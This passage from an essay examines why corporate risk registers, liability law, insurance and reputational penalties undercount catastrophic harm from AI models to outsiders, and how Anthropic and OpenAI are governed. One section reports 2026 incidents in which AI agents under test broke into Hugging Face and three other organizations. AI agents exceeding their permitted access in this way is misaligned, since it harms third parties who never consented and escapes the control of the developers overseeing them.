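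The increase is modest, but the ruling removed only one source of liability. The subsidiaries themselves could still be liable, and other environmental laws still applied. The study also concerns routine emissions, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a catastrophe.

Governments can respond by raising fines, but Admati and colleagues argue that shareholders may undo much of the effect. In their theoretical model, a manager divides limited resources between an activity that benefits society and one that harms it. The government sets the fines, and the corporation then chooses the manager's pay contract that gives shareholders the most profit after fines. A large increase in fines would generally reduce the harm if the contract stayed the same, but the corporation can rewrite it.

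Suppose a manager owns 1% of a company and can earn it $1 billion by doing something harmful. Her share is $10 million. An expected personal fine of $12 million would deter her. If the board raises her stake to 1.5%, her share becomes $15 million and she goes ahead. (The numbers are invented, but Admati and colleagues describe this move, and they point out that companies can also insure their managers against such fines.)

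They also find that reducing fines for companies that report themselves can increase total harm, because it makes the misconduct more profitable until they report it. These findings assume that misconduct is profitable even after fines. The evidence they cite suggests that it sometimes is, including an estimate by Atkinson, one of them, that the largest violations of the US Clean Air Act remain profitable after the penalty. Whether releasing a risky AI model would count as misconduct depends on what the law requires of developers.

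The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, shows that payment can fall far short of the harm even when the company is rich. Methyl isocyanate escaped at night from a pesticide plant into the surrounding neighborhoods. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary in which the American company Union Carbide held just over half the shares. India's government took over the victims' claims, sued for about $3.3 billion, and settled in 1989 for $470 million. Official counts later reached 5,295 deaths and more than half a million injuries.

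If the whole settlement had gone to the families of the dead, with nothing for the injured, they would have received about $89,000 per death. If each life is valued at $1 million, the deaths alone represent $5.3 billion in harm, about 11 times the settlement.

Union Carbide could have paid more than the $470 million Bhopal settlement, since its annual sales before the disaster were above $9 billion. The settlement fell short of the harm because an American judge sent the case to India in 1986, the company blamed sabotage and denied responsibility for its subsidiary's plant, and the Indian government settled for all of the victims together. India asked its Supreme Court in 2010 to order more money, and the court refused in 2023.

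Bhopal is an extreme case. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed 11 workers and polluted the US Gulf coast, cost BP more than $60 billion. That harm occurred in a rich country with strong oil pollution laws, and there was little doubt about who was responsible for the well. A pathogen that crosses borders after a stranger misuses a model looks more like Bhopal in this respect.

### Who would insure it?

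Insurance could close part of the gap, because the insurer's money would be available to the victims along with the company's. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst.

But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full cover. On the illustrative figures, a fairly priced policy for the whole $10 trillion would cost at least $100 billion a year and save the shareholders an expected $13 billion, so they would be paying mostly to protect other people.

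Probably no one would sell such a policy anyway. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that any single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company adds that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, which would leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses". These include liabilities for misuse by third parties and for the models' own behavior, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

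Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, so a warning there is weak evidence that the danger is large. But this warning is consistent with what insurers are doing. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Some new AI-specific policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which seems to rule out most frontier models.

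The amounts available are also tiny by comparison. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI might have as much as $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks, though its sources disagreed about the figure. That is 0.003% of $10 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle claims.

### Proposals to make developers pay for more of the harm

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes shared residual liability. If a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from inputs such as computing power and revenue from AI products. He models this on the associations through which American insurers pay a failed insurer's customers.

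Five developers of Anthropic's size would together have $6.5 trillion of market value to lose, so the industry's expected loss would rise from $13 billion to as much as $65 billion a year. Their combined cash would be about $660 billion, so victims would still recover less than 7% of the harm.

The usual objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. Friedman replies that the others should pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He concedes that this may be unwise if, for example, the company was close to a major safety breakthrough.

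Friedman's reply deals with the objection, but the responsible company still can't lose more than everything it has, so any additional care has to come from its rivals. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on audits and set up joint insurance, as many large American law firms have done. They might, but they would need to see much of each other's secret work. He suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law to remove any doubt that they may cooperate. He also acknowledges that the scheme does little if courts rarely find developers liable.

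In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The company would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still exists and has money.

One difficulty is the size of the award. Suppose there is one $10 trillion catastrophe for every 100 misuse incidents that do $100 million of harm each. About $8.7 trillion of the catastrophe exceeds Anthropic's market value. Spreading that excess over the 100 incidents would require punitive damages of $87 billion for each. Anthropic has enough cash to pay that once. But the award would be 870 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. A court would also have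 to estimate how many such incidents there are for each catastrophe, which nobody knows how to do.

Trout prefers a narrow insurance mandate that would cover catastrophic risks but not routine ones. It would encourage the major developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, and forbid a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. He expects insurers to do the most good where an accident hurts people other than the developer's customers, since customers can already punish a company by leaving. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and might profit from such a rule, although he states that it did not fund the research.

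The main objection is that an insurer can be judgment-proof too. A mutual owned by a few developers would have little money beyond what they put in, and without a record of past catastrophes it would struggle to set premiums. It could still inspect its members and demand safeguards, and Trout sees most of the benefit in this.

American nuclear power combines compulsory insurance with shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each operator buys a private policy, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all operators contribute to a common fund. The two layers total roughly $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at about that amount and leaves Congress to decide who pays for any damage beyond it.

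## Reputational risk as a stand-in for harm to the public

Managers worry about how an accident would look even when no court would make their company pay for it. Reputational risk is the risk that people will think worse of a company and then deal with it on worse terms, or stop dealing with it. Customers leave, lenders charge more and good staff go elsewhere. If these losses were about as large as the harm to the public, they would make up for the damages that courts fail to award.

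In many risk registers, harm to the public appears only as reputational risk. Curtis and Carey's severity scale includes press coverage and market share but not ruined fisheries. A manager who wants the chemical tank taken seriously can argue that a leak would bring "lasting bad press nationally", which rates a 4. The rating then depends on how much attention newspapers would give the leak.

This way of thinking is fairly recent. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, traces it to 1995, when Shell tried to dispose of Brent Spar, an old oil storage buoy, at sea. He recounts that campaigners organized boycotts of Shell's filling stations, particularly in Germany, and the company lost money. Consultants and conferences on reputation followed.

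Brent Spar is an awkward founding case because sea disposal was, according to the calculations, the least harmful option for the environment. By Power's account, Shell's mistake was failing to explain this to the public. Greenpeace, which led the campaign, later apologized for overstating how much oil was left on board. Shell's reputation therefore suffered badly over a plan that may have been the best one available.

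### Managing blame instead of danger

Power distinguishes primary risk, the danger itself, from secondary risk, the danger of getting blamed for it. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are badly wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money and reputation as a result.

He argues that organizations have been moving their effort from primary to secondary risk, including those whose job is to handle risks for other people, such as professions, insurers and governments. He considers it rational to spend money on avoiding blame when blame is damaging, but the results can be useless to everyone else. University references became so bland that employers hired consultants to check candidates instead. Employees also spend more time showing that they followed procedures, which distracts them from the dangers the procedures were meant to address.

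Managing reputation can displace safety. Suppose an AI developer estimates a 10% chance that somebody will seriously misuse its model, and a 50% chance that the press would then blame the developer, costing it $1 billion in lost business. Its expected reputational loss is $50 million. A $20 million safeguard that halves the chance of misuse would reduce that expected loss by $25 million, so it looks worth buying.

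Now suppose a $2 million publicity campaign would halve the chance of blame. It would also save $25 million and is much cheaper than the safeguard, so the developer buys it first. The expected loss is now $25 million, and halving the chance of misuse would save only $12.5 million, so the safeguard no longer pays for itself. The developer has managed its reputational risk well, but the public is as exposed to misuse as before.

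Power offers examples rather than measurements, and he calls his reading of twenty years of accountancy magazines "impressionistic". He also acknowledges the objection that reputational risk is a primary risk for a company whose main asset is its good name. This is true from the company's point of view, but it doesn't help the people exposed to the model, who would want the developer to buy the safeguard.

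How much displacement there is depends partly on how closely reputational losses follow the harm, and economists have measured that.

### How to measure a reputational penalty

The usual method is an event study, which measures how a company's share price reacts to a piece of news. Researchers first estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the part of the movement that this doesn't explain:

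$$\text{abnormal return} = R_i - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_m)$$

Here *R*<sub>i</sub> is the return on the company's share, *R*<sub>m</sub> is the return on the market, and *α* and *β* describe the share's usual relationship to the market. The researchers turn the abnormal fall into money and subtract what the company has to pay:

$$\text{reputational loss} = \text{abnormal fall in value} - \text{fines} - \text{compensation} - \text{clean-up costs}$$

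Suppose a company worth $10 billion admits to wrongdoing and its shares drop 3% on a day when the market drops 1%. If its shares normally move in line with the market, the abnormal fall is 2%, or $200 million. If fines and compensation come to $50 million, the remaining $150 million is the reputational loss.

The remainder is attributed to reputation only by elimination. It might also include the cost of lawsuits that investors expect later, or profits the company will lose by ending a lucrative practice. Investors may also misjudge the news.

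### What polluters lose

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) applied this method to pollution in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. According to a summary of the same title by Mirova, an asset manager, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report of each, and compared those returns with the fines, which they could document for 148 of the violations.

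The companies lost a statistically significant amount of market value, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. Companies with bigger legal penalties lost more value. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that polluters are disciplined mostly by the law and that reputation adds little.

This result has held up. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original findings and then repeated the analysis on newer data. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the check wasn't fully independent. In the newer data, share prices fell by less, and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value.

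Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, studied environmental news about listed American companies from 1980 to 2009 and found that share prices fell significantly when the news was of irresponsible behavior. Karpoff and colleagues also found a significant fall. The two studies would conflict only if the fall Flammer found were clearly larger than the cost of penalties and clean-up, which can't be established from a fall in the share price alone.

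Reputation seems to be a poor remedy for gaps in legal liability. If a polluter's market losses roughly match its legal penalties, one that avoids the penalties probably avoids most of the losses too.

### What banks lose, and to whom

Reputational penalties can be very large when the victims are the company's own customers or investors. The best evidence comes from a study of British cases, *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015). British regulators at the time announced nothing until they had finished a case and set the penalty, and private lawsuits afterwards were rare. American cases tend to reach the public in stages, as rumors, an investigation, a verdict and then lawsuits, which makes it hard to know when investors learned what.

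The researchers started with 341 enforcement announcements from 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They removed cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was still unknown, or other news about the company came out at the same time, which left 40. They measured abnormal returns from the day before each announcement to the day after.

On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. It was about five times fines and compensation combined, based on the averages Armour and colleagues report: 1.41% of a company's market value for the reputational loss, 0.15% for fines and 0.12% for compensation. Their conclusion says the losses were about nine times fines and compensation combined, but this appears to be a mistake.

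The average conceals a split according to who was harmed:

| Share of market value | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 26 | 14 |
| Abnormal change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% (not significant) |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None |

Companies that harmed outsiders paid somewhat higher fines relative to their value, and investors didn't penalize them any further. Adding the excluded cases back, for a sample of up to 80, didn't change the pattern.

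The sample of fourteen cases is small enough that it could miss a modest penalty. The wrongs were also mild compared with a catastrophe. Nobody died, and the harm to outsiders came from things like manipulating a share price or failing to report trades.

Some of the companies had failed to check their clients properly for money laundering. These cases resemble AI misuse, such as when a developer's model helps somebody make a weapon, because the company's customer harms strangers and the company fails to stop him. In the British sample, there was no sign that such failures reduced a company's market value by more than the fine.

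Other research supports this. Karpoff, Lee and Martin's *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) estimates that when companies mislead their investors, the reputational loss is more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. But Armour and colleagues note that a large study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith found smaller reputational losses, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

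### Why harming strangers is cheaper

Armour and colleagues explain the split by whether the people harmed can change their dealings with the company. A customer who bought a bad pension from a bank has reason to expect bad treatment again, so he leaves or stays only at a better price. An investor who received important news late will pay less for the shares. The reputational loss is the present value of the worse terms the company will face in future.

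The fishing towns downstream of the chemical plant don't do business with the manufacturer, so they can't respond to the leak by offering it worse terms. The manufacturer's customers still get the same chemical at the same price, and unless the leak makes them doubt the product, they have no selfish reason to go elsewhere.

The researchers also considered whether the losses might be profits that the companies had to give up when they stopped misbehaving. If so, the losses should have been bigger where the misconduct had clearly been profitable, such as selling people unsuitable products. Among the cases that harmed customers or investors, the losses were no bigger where this was so.

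Customers can act on a stranger's behalf, as Shell's did when they boycotted the company over Brent Spar. But somebody had to organize them, they could buy petrol from a nearby competitor at no extra cost, and they were misinformed about the harm. A business that has built its software around one AI model would find it harder to boycott the model's developer.

### The agent break-ins of 2026

In 2026, two AI developers harmed outsiders in widely publicized incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, including on other computers. OpenAI described its part in the attack in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during tests it had set up wrongly. Software that one of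 the models planted ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The victims had not asked to test the models that invaded their systems. Most were third parties in the sense that the harm didn't come through anything they had bought. Hugging Face is a partial exception because OpenAI has published some models there.

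OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and paused training again in September after further incidents. Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses cost money, though neither company has published how much.

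Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The breach can't fully explain that investigation, because Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role.

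The inquiries qualify the explanation that Armour and colleagues give. Strangers have no business to withdraw from a developer, but senators and other politicians may take an interest in how it treats them. If they do, the developer can suffer for harming strangers without losing any customers.

The customers do seem to have stayed. The Business Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. Axios put it near $70 billion in late September, citing unnamed sources. The Paypers instead reports that OpenAI gave investors a figure of $50 billion, with $70 billion as the forecast for the end of the year. These figures conflict and are unaudited, but they all indicate growth. Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The growth rate in Gândul's *Anthropic a debutat pe Nasdaq cu o evaluare record* implies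 that this was thirteen times as much as a year earlier.

The companies may still have lost business because of the break-ins. OpenAI released a new flagship model in September and cut the prices of its cheaper ones, and both companies might have grown even faster without the incidents. An event study can't test this, because neither company's shares were trading on a stock exchange in July.

### Anthropic's listing in November

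Anthropic did have a share price from 19 November. By then, investors had had months to think about the break-ins and the chance to read the company's prospectus, which warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Demand still exceeded $500 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), but charged $83. Trading opened at $111.50.

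Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $81.91 on 24 November, their first close below the offer price.

The coverage mostly attributes the fall in the share price to causes other than the break-ins. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* mentions a broad fall in technology shares, high data center costs and rising interest rates. It lists sales by insiders and competition from cheaper models that anyone can download among the risks ahead. Mint notes that the hacking incidents have brought more public scrutiny of AI safety, but it doesn't say they moved the price.

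Investors had also been lowering their estimates of Anthropic's value before the listing. The Paypers reports that in early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut that estimate to about $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and cut it again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November.

Anthropic lost roughly $200 billion in market value in the three trading days after its debut, and a reputational penalty could be part of that loss. The 2.31% loss that Armour and colleagues found for harm to customers and investors would have come to about $30 billion on a market value of $1.3 trillion. Researchers can find a 2% effect by averaging over dozens of companies and subtracting the movements of the market, but not in a single share that has traded for less than a week.

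### Business customers who want safety

Anthropic's defenders could object that all this underrates how much its customers care about safety. An Associated Press story describes how Anthropic courts businesses by stressing its attention to safety. The company also depends on a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, that are large enough to make demands, and its prospectus warns that losing even one could hurt its business.

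In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst treats out-of-control agents as a real risk for investors. The analyst expects this risk to show up as lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment or lost trust among business customers, and notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand.

This is a good argument about some harms. A customer that hears about an agent breaking into Hugging Face may well wonder what the agent would do inside its own network, even if it has no connection to Hugging Face. In cases like this, a developer that protects its customers will also protect many outsiders.

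The argument is much weaker for the pathogen. A model that gives a terrorist too much help with biology can still process invoices reliably. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites the firm's own survey of 820 AI decision-makers, in which 55% of organizations named reliability and invented answers as their biggest challenge with generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security. These are sensible concerns for customers, but a developer could satisfy them on all of these points without making it any harder for a user to build a weapon.

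Customers might still leave an AI company after mass deaths, out of disgust or to protect their own reputations. Nobody has studied how they would react, and the evidence from money laundering is a poor guide to something so much worse. Because customers would leave only after the deaths, the prospect of losing them deters a developer only if its managers expect that loss and take it seriously at a likelihood of 1 in 10,000. The loss also can't exceed what the company is worth, the same limit that makes a developer judgment-proof.

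### When one developer's accident hurts them all

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious accident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's models were not involved. This might seem to make every developer more careful, since they all have more to lose.

Shared reputational damage gives AI developers more to lose from each other's accidents, but not from their own. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a major accident, and an accident at any of them would cost every one of them $300 billion. Each developer then expects to lose about $15 billion a year, of which $3 billion comes from its own accidents and $12 billion depends on what its rivals do.

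Suppose also that a safeguard costing $4 billion a year would halve a developer's own risk. It would save that developer $1.5 billion and its four rivals a combined $6 billion. No developer would buy it on financial grounds alone, although it would save the industry as a whole more than it cost.

Shared blame can even make a developer less careful than it would otherwise be. If customers could tell careful developers from careless ones, they would desert the one that caused the accident and go to its rivals. That developer might then lose $900 billion instead of $300 billion, and the safeguard would save it $4.5 billion a year, enough to justify the price. If customers blame the whole industry equally, they have nowhere better to go, and the careless developer keeps more of its business. (Regulation that came on top of the lost customers would add to its loss, so the effect can also run the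 other way.)

Shared exposure does give each developer a stronger interest in how the others behave. Friedman's shared liability would have a similar effect, but a shared bad reputation gives no one the right to inspect a rival's work. Common rules could do more. In the example, if only one developer bought the safeguard, it would be $2.5 billion a year worse off, but if a rule made all five buy it, each would be $3.5 billion better off.

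## Whose objectives a company's risk is measured against

Fines, damages, insurance premiums and lost customers turn harm to outsiders into a cost for the company, but that cost doesn't reflect much of the harm. A company may be able to account for the harm more directly, because COSO and ISO both define risk by its effect on objectives and leave the choice of objectives to the company. If a developer's board adopts "do not cause mass harm" as an objective, then 100,000 deaths defeat that objective whether or not anybody sues, and the developer has to rate them as severe. On this view, the frameworks are neutral, and a risk register leaves out harm to outsiders only because the board chose narrow objectives.

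For this to protect anyone, three things have to be true:

1. The company may lawfully adopt such an objective.
2. The objective can outweigh profit when the two conflict.
3. Someone can make the company keep to it.

### Adopting the objective

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, as are most large American companies. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must ultimately act for its shareholders' financial benefit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defense at the classified-ads site craigslist because the site's two controlling shareholders had justified the defense by their wish to run craigslist as a community service.

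But directors have wide discretion in practice. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and acted in good faith. A board that pays for safeguards can argue that accidents are bad for business in the long run, and a court won't check whether the safeguards save more than they cost.

Directors have less freedom to put other interests ahead of shareholders' when somebody wants to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Twitter as an example. Elon Musk offered so much, in Gadinis's account, that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum.

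A public benefit corporation avoids this problem. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Anthropic's named benefit is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. People whom a pathogen might kill clearly count as materially affected, so such a company may lawfully adopt the objective.

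### When safety costs money

Delaware's statute sets no weights for the three interests. Directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. In the running example, a board could therefore give up the $3 billion of revenue to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, but it could probably also release the model.

Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities in pursuit of its public benefit, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes a warning that the company's decisions may conflict even with long-term financial interests. These warnings make it harder for investors to complain later, but they don't commit Anthropic to anything. The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks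 it plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. On his reading, the company won't slow frontier development unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own AI research.

The objective "benefit humanity" also differs from "do not cause mass harm". Suppose the directors believe the model will help scientists find a treatment that saves 1,000 lives. Releasing it would cause ten deaths on average, so directors who cared only about humanity would still release it. A limit, such as no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing 1,000 deaths, would prevent the release.

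A mission to do good can therefore make a board more willing to expose outsiders to danger, especially if the directors overestimate that good. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" really believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask how to measure that good.

### What a board must monitor

Even without a public benefit in its charter, a Delaware company's board has to pay some attention to safety. In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals, a Delaware court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Under the rule that developed from the case, directors are liable if they set up no such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the problems it reveals. The judge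 in *Caremark* thought such claims against directors might be the hardest to win in corporate law.

Suing directors for failing to oversee risk has become somewhat easier since *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and never heard about the positive tests that managers had received. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

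In 2021, a lower Delaware court applied this reasoning to Boeing and let that case go ahead too. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem.

A frontier AI developer whose board had no way of hearing about dangerous test results would plausibly be in the same position. So the law gives directors a reason to put catastrophic misuse in the risk register and have someone report on it.

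The duty of oversight gives directors much less reason to act on what they hear. It requires them to monitor, so a board that reads every test result, discusses it and then lawfully releases the model has probably done its duty. In 2009, the same court dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk isn't bad faith. An oversight claim is also weaker where no law covers the danger, and Blue Bell and Boeing were already bound by laws on food and aircraft safety.

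The claim in an oversight suit also belongs to the company, and shareholders sue the directors on its behalf to recover what it lost through the lapse. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The families of the dead got none of it and had to bring their own cases. The judge acknowledged that the dead and their families were the main victims, but wrote that corporate law recognizes "another set of victims", meaning the company and its shareholders. An oversight suit therefore measures the directors' failure by the company's loss, which is also the measure used in the severity scales.

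### Who can sue over the public benefit

Delaware allows shareholders of a public benefit corporation to sue if its directors fail to balance the three interests. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, which puts the threshold at about 24,400 shares, so thousands of investors probably qualify.

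Outsiders can't sue the board for striking the wrong balance because, under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit or in how the company's conduct affects them. A family that lost someone to the pathogen could still try an ordinary lawsuit, with all its difficulties. A charity that bought $2 million of shares could challenge the board's balancing, but only in decisions made after it bought them, and it would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the release.

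This leaves enforcement mostly to people who want the share price to rise. They may well sue if the board gives up too much profit, but they have less reason to sue if it takes too much risk with strangers' lives.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to fix this with a second body. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who would choose a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it is a purpose trust, which trustees manage for a stated purpose rather than for the benefit of particular people. The company and some groups of long-standing shareholders could enforce the 2023 trust agreement, but the public could not.

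The Tech Portal reports that the trust now elects four of the seven directors. The filing is more careful. It says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority, and Ortutay explains the qualification:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust |
| 3 | Other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority |
| 1 | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

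Ortutay adds that the founders will probably control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. So the trust and the founders can each count on three seats, and neither side can fill the seventh without the other.

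The founders' majority comes from one special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. They decide by majority how to cast it, so four of the seven can control its votes. If they can't agree, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Each founder will also have 1.6% of the total vote through personal holdings, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express). If all seven vote together, they have about 61%.

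The trust can't dismiss the chief executive or set strategy. If the trustees think a release is too dangerous, they can advise against it or replace directors, though Gadinis points out that they may be unable to replace a majority. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees voting together can also overrule the trust. The trust has a mixed record of using its powers. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four seats fell vacant in May 2026, and on 7 October the seat was still empty and the trust agreement was still secret.

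This structure protects Anthropic's founders from investors who would punish caution, because ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders if they want to hold back a dangerous model. But the trust has no reliable way to stop the founders from releasing one. The objective is therefore about as strong as the founders' commitment to it, at least until most of them have left and their special share lapses.

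### OpenAI's rule for safety decisions

OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the conversion in return for written commitments. These commitments let the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoint and remove the company's directors, and let a committee of the foundation halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

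On paper this goes further than Anthropic's charter, because it ranks safety above profit instead of balancing them. An attorney general can also enforce the foundation's duties as a charity, without owning shares or showing that the company lost money.

The rule has two weak points. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a director could sincerely believe that a risky release serves the mission. And when the conversion took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

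OpenAI has also shown how formal control can fail. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days, after almost all the staff had threatened to leave. In a paper reported by Fortune, the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter count only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. They are OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where the arrangement, in Fortune's words, "ended in spectacular failure". Three cases are too few to show that such guardians never work, but nobody has yet shown that they work when billions of dollars are at stake.

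### Shareholders who own the whole market

All of this assumes that shareholders want each company to count only its own losses. Two American law professors, Madison Condon in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) and Jeffrey Gordon in *Systematic Stewardship* (2021), have questioned that assumption. Pension funds and index funds own a small piece of nearly every listed company, so when one company damages the others, these funds lose money on their other holdings.

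Condon's main example is climate change, where a fund may gain if an oil company it owns sells less oil. Gordon concentrates on systematic risks, which hit the whole market at once. Owning many companies protects an investor against the bankruptcy of one, but not against a financial crisis or a pandemic. He argues that fund managers should therefore press companies to reduce such risks, purely for the sake of their clients' returns.

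The argument can reverse a decision. Let *G* be the profit from releasing a model, *p* the chance of a catastrophe, *V* the value of the developer and *D* the loss in value of all other listed companies:

$$\text{expected gain to owners of the developer alone} = G - pV$$

$$\text{expected gain to owners of the whole market} = G - p(V + D)$$

Suppose the release in the running example earns a profit of $800 million, the developer is worth $20 billion, and a pandemic would take $10 trillion off the value of other companies. For investors who own only the developer, the 1-in-10,000 risk carries an expected loss of $2 million, which leaves an expected gain of $798 million from the release. Investors who own every company expect to lose another $1 billion through their other shares. Their expected loss from the release is $202 million, so they should want the developer to hold the model back.

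But these investors also share in the benefits to other companies, so they would want the model released if it would raise its customers' profits by $300 million.

Delaware's courts have declined to make this idea part of directors' duties. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider how its conduct might hurt diversified investors through their other holdings. The judge dismissed the claim because directors owe their duties to investors as owners of that particular company.

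Diversified investors can still vote, but a founder with enough votes can ignore them. The Straits Times reports that Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, for years resisted activist shareholders' attempts to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. At Anthropic, investors other than the founders will have at most about 39% of the votes, and most shares held by strategic partners such as Google and Amazon have no vote.

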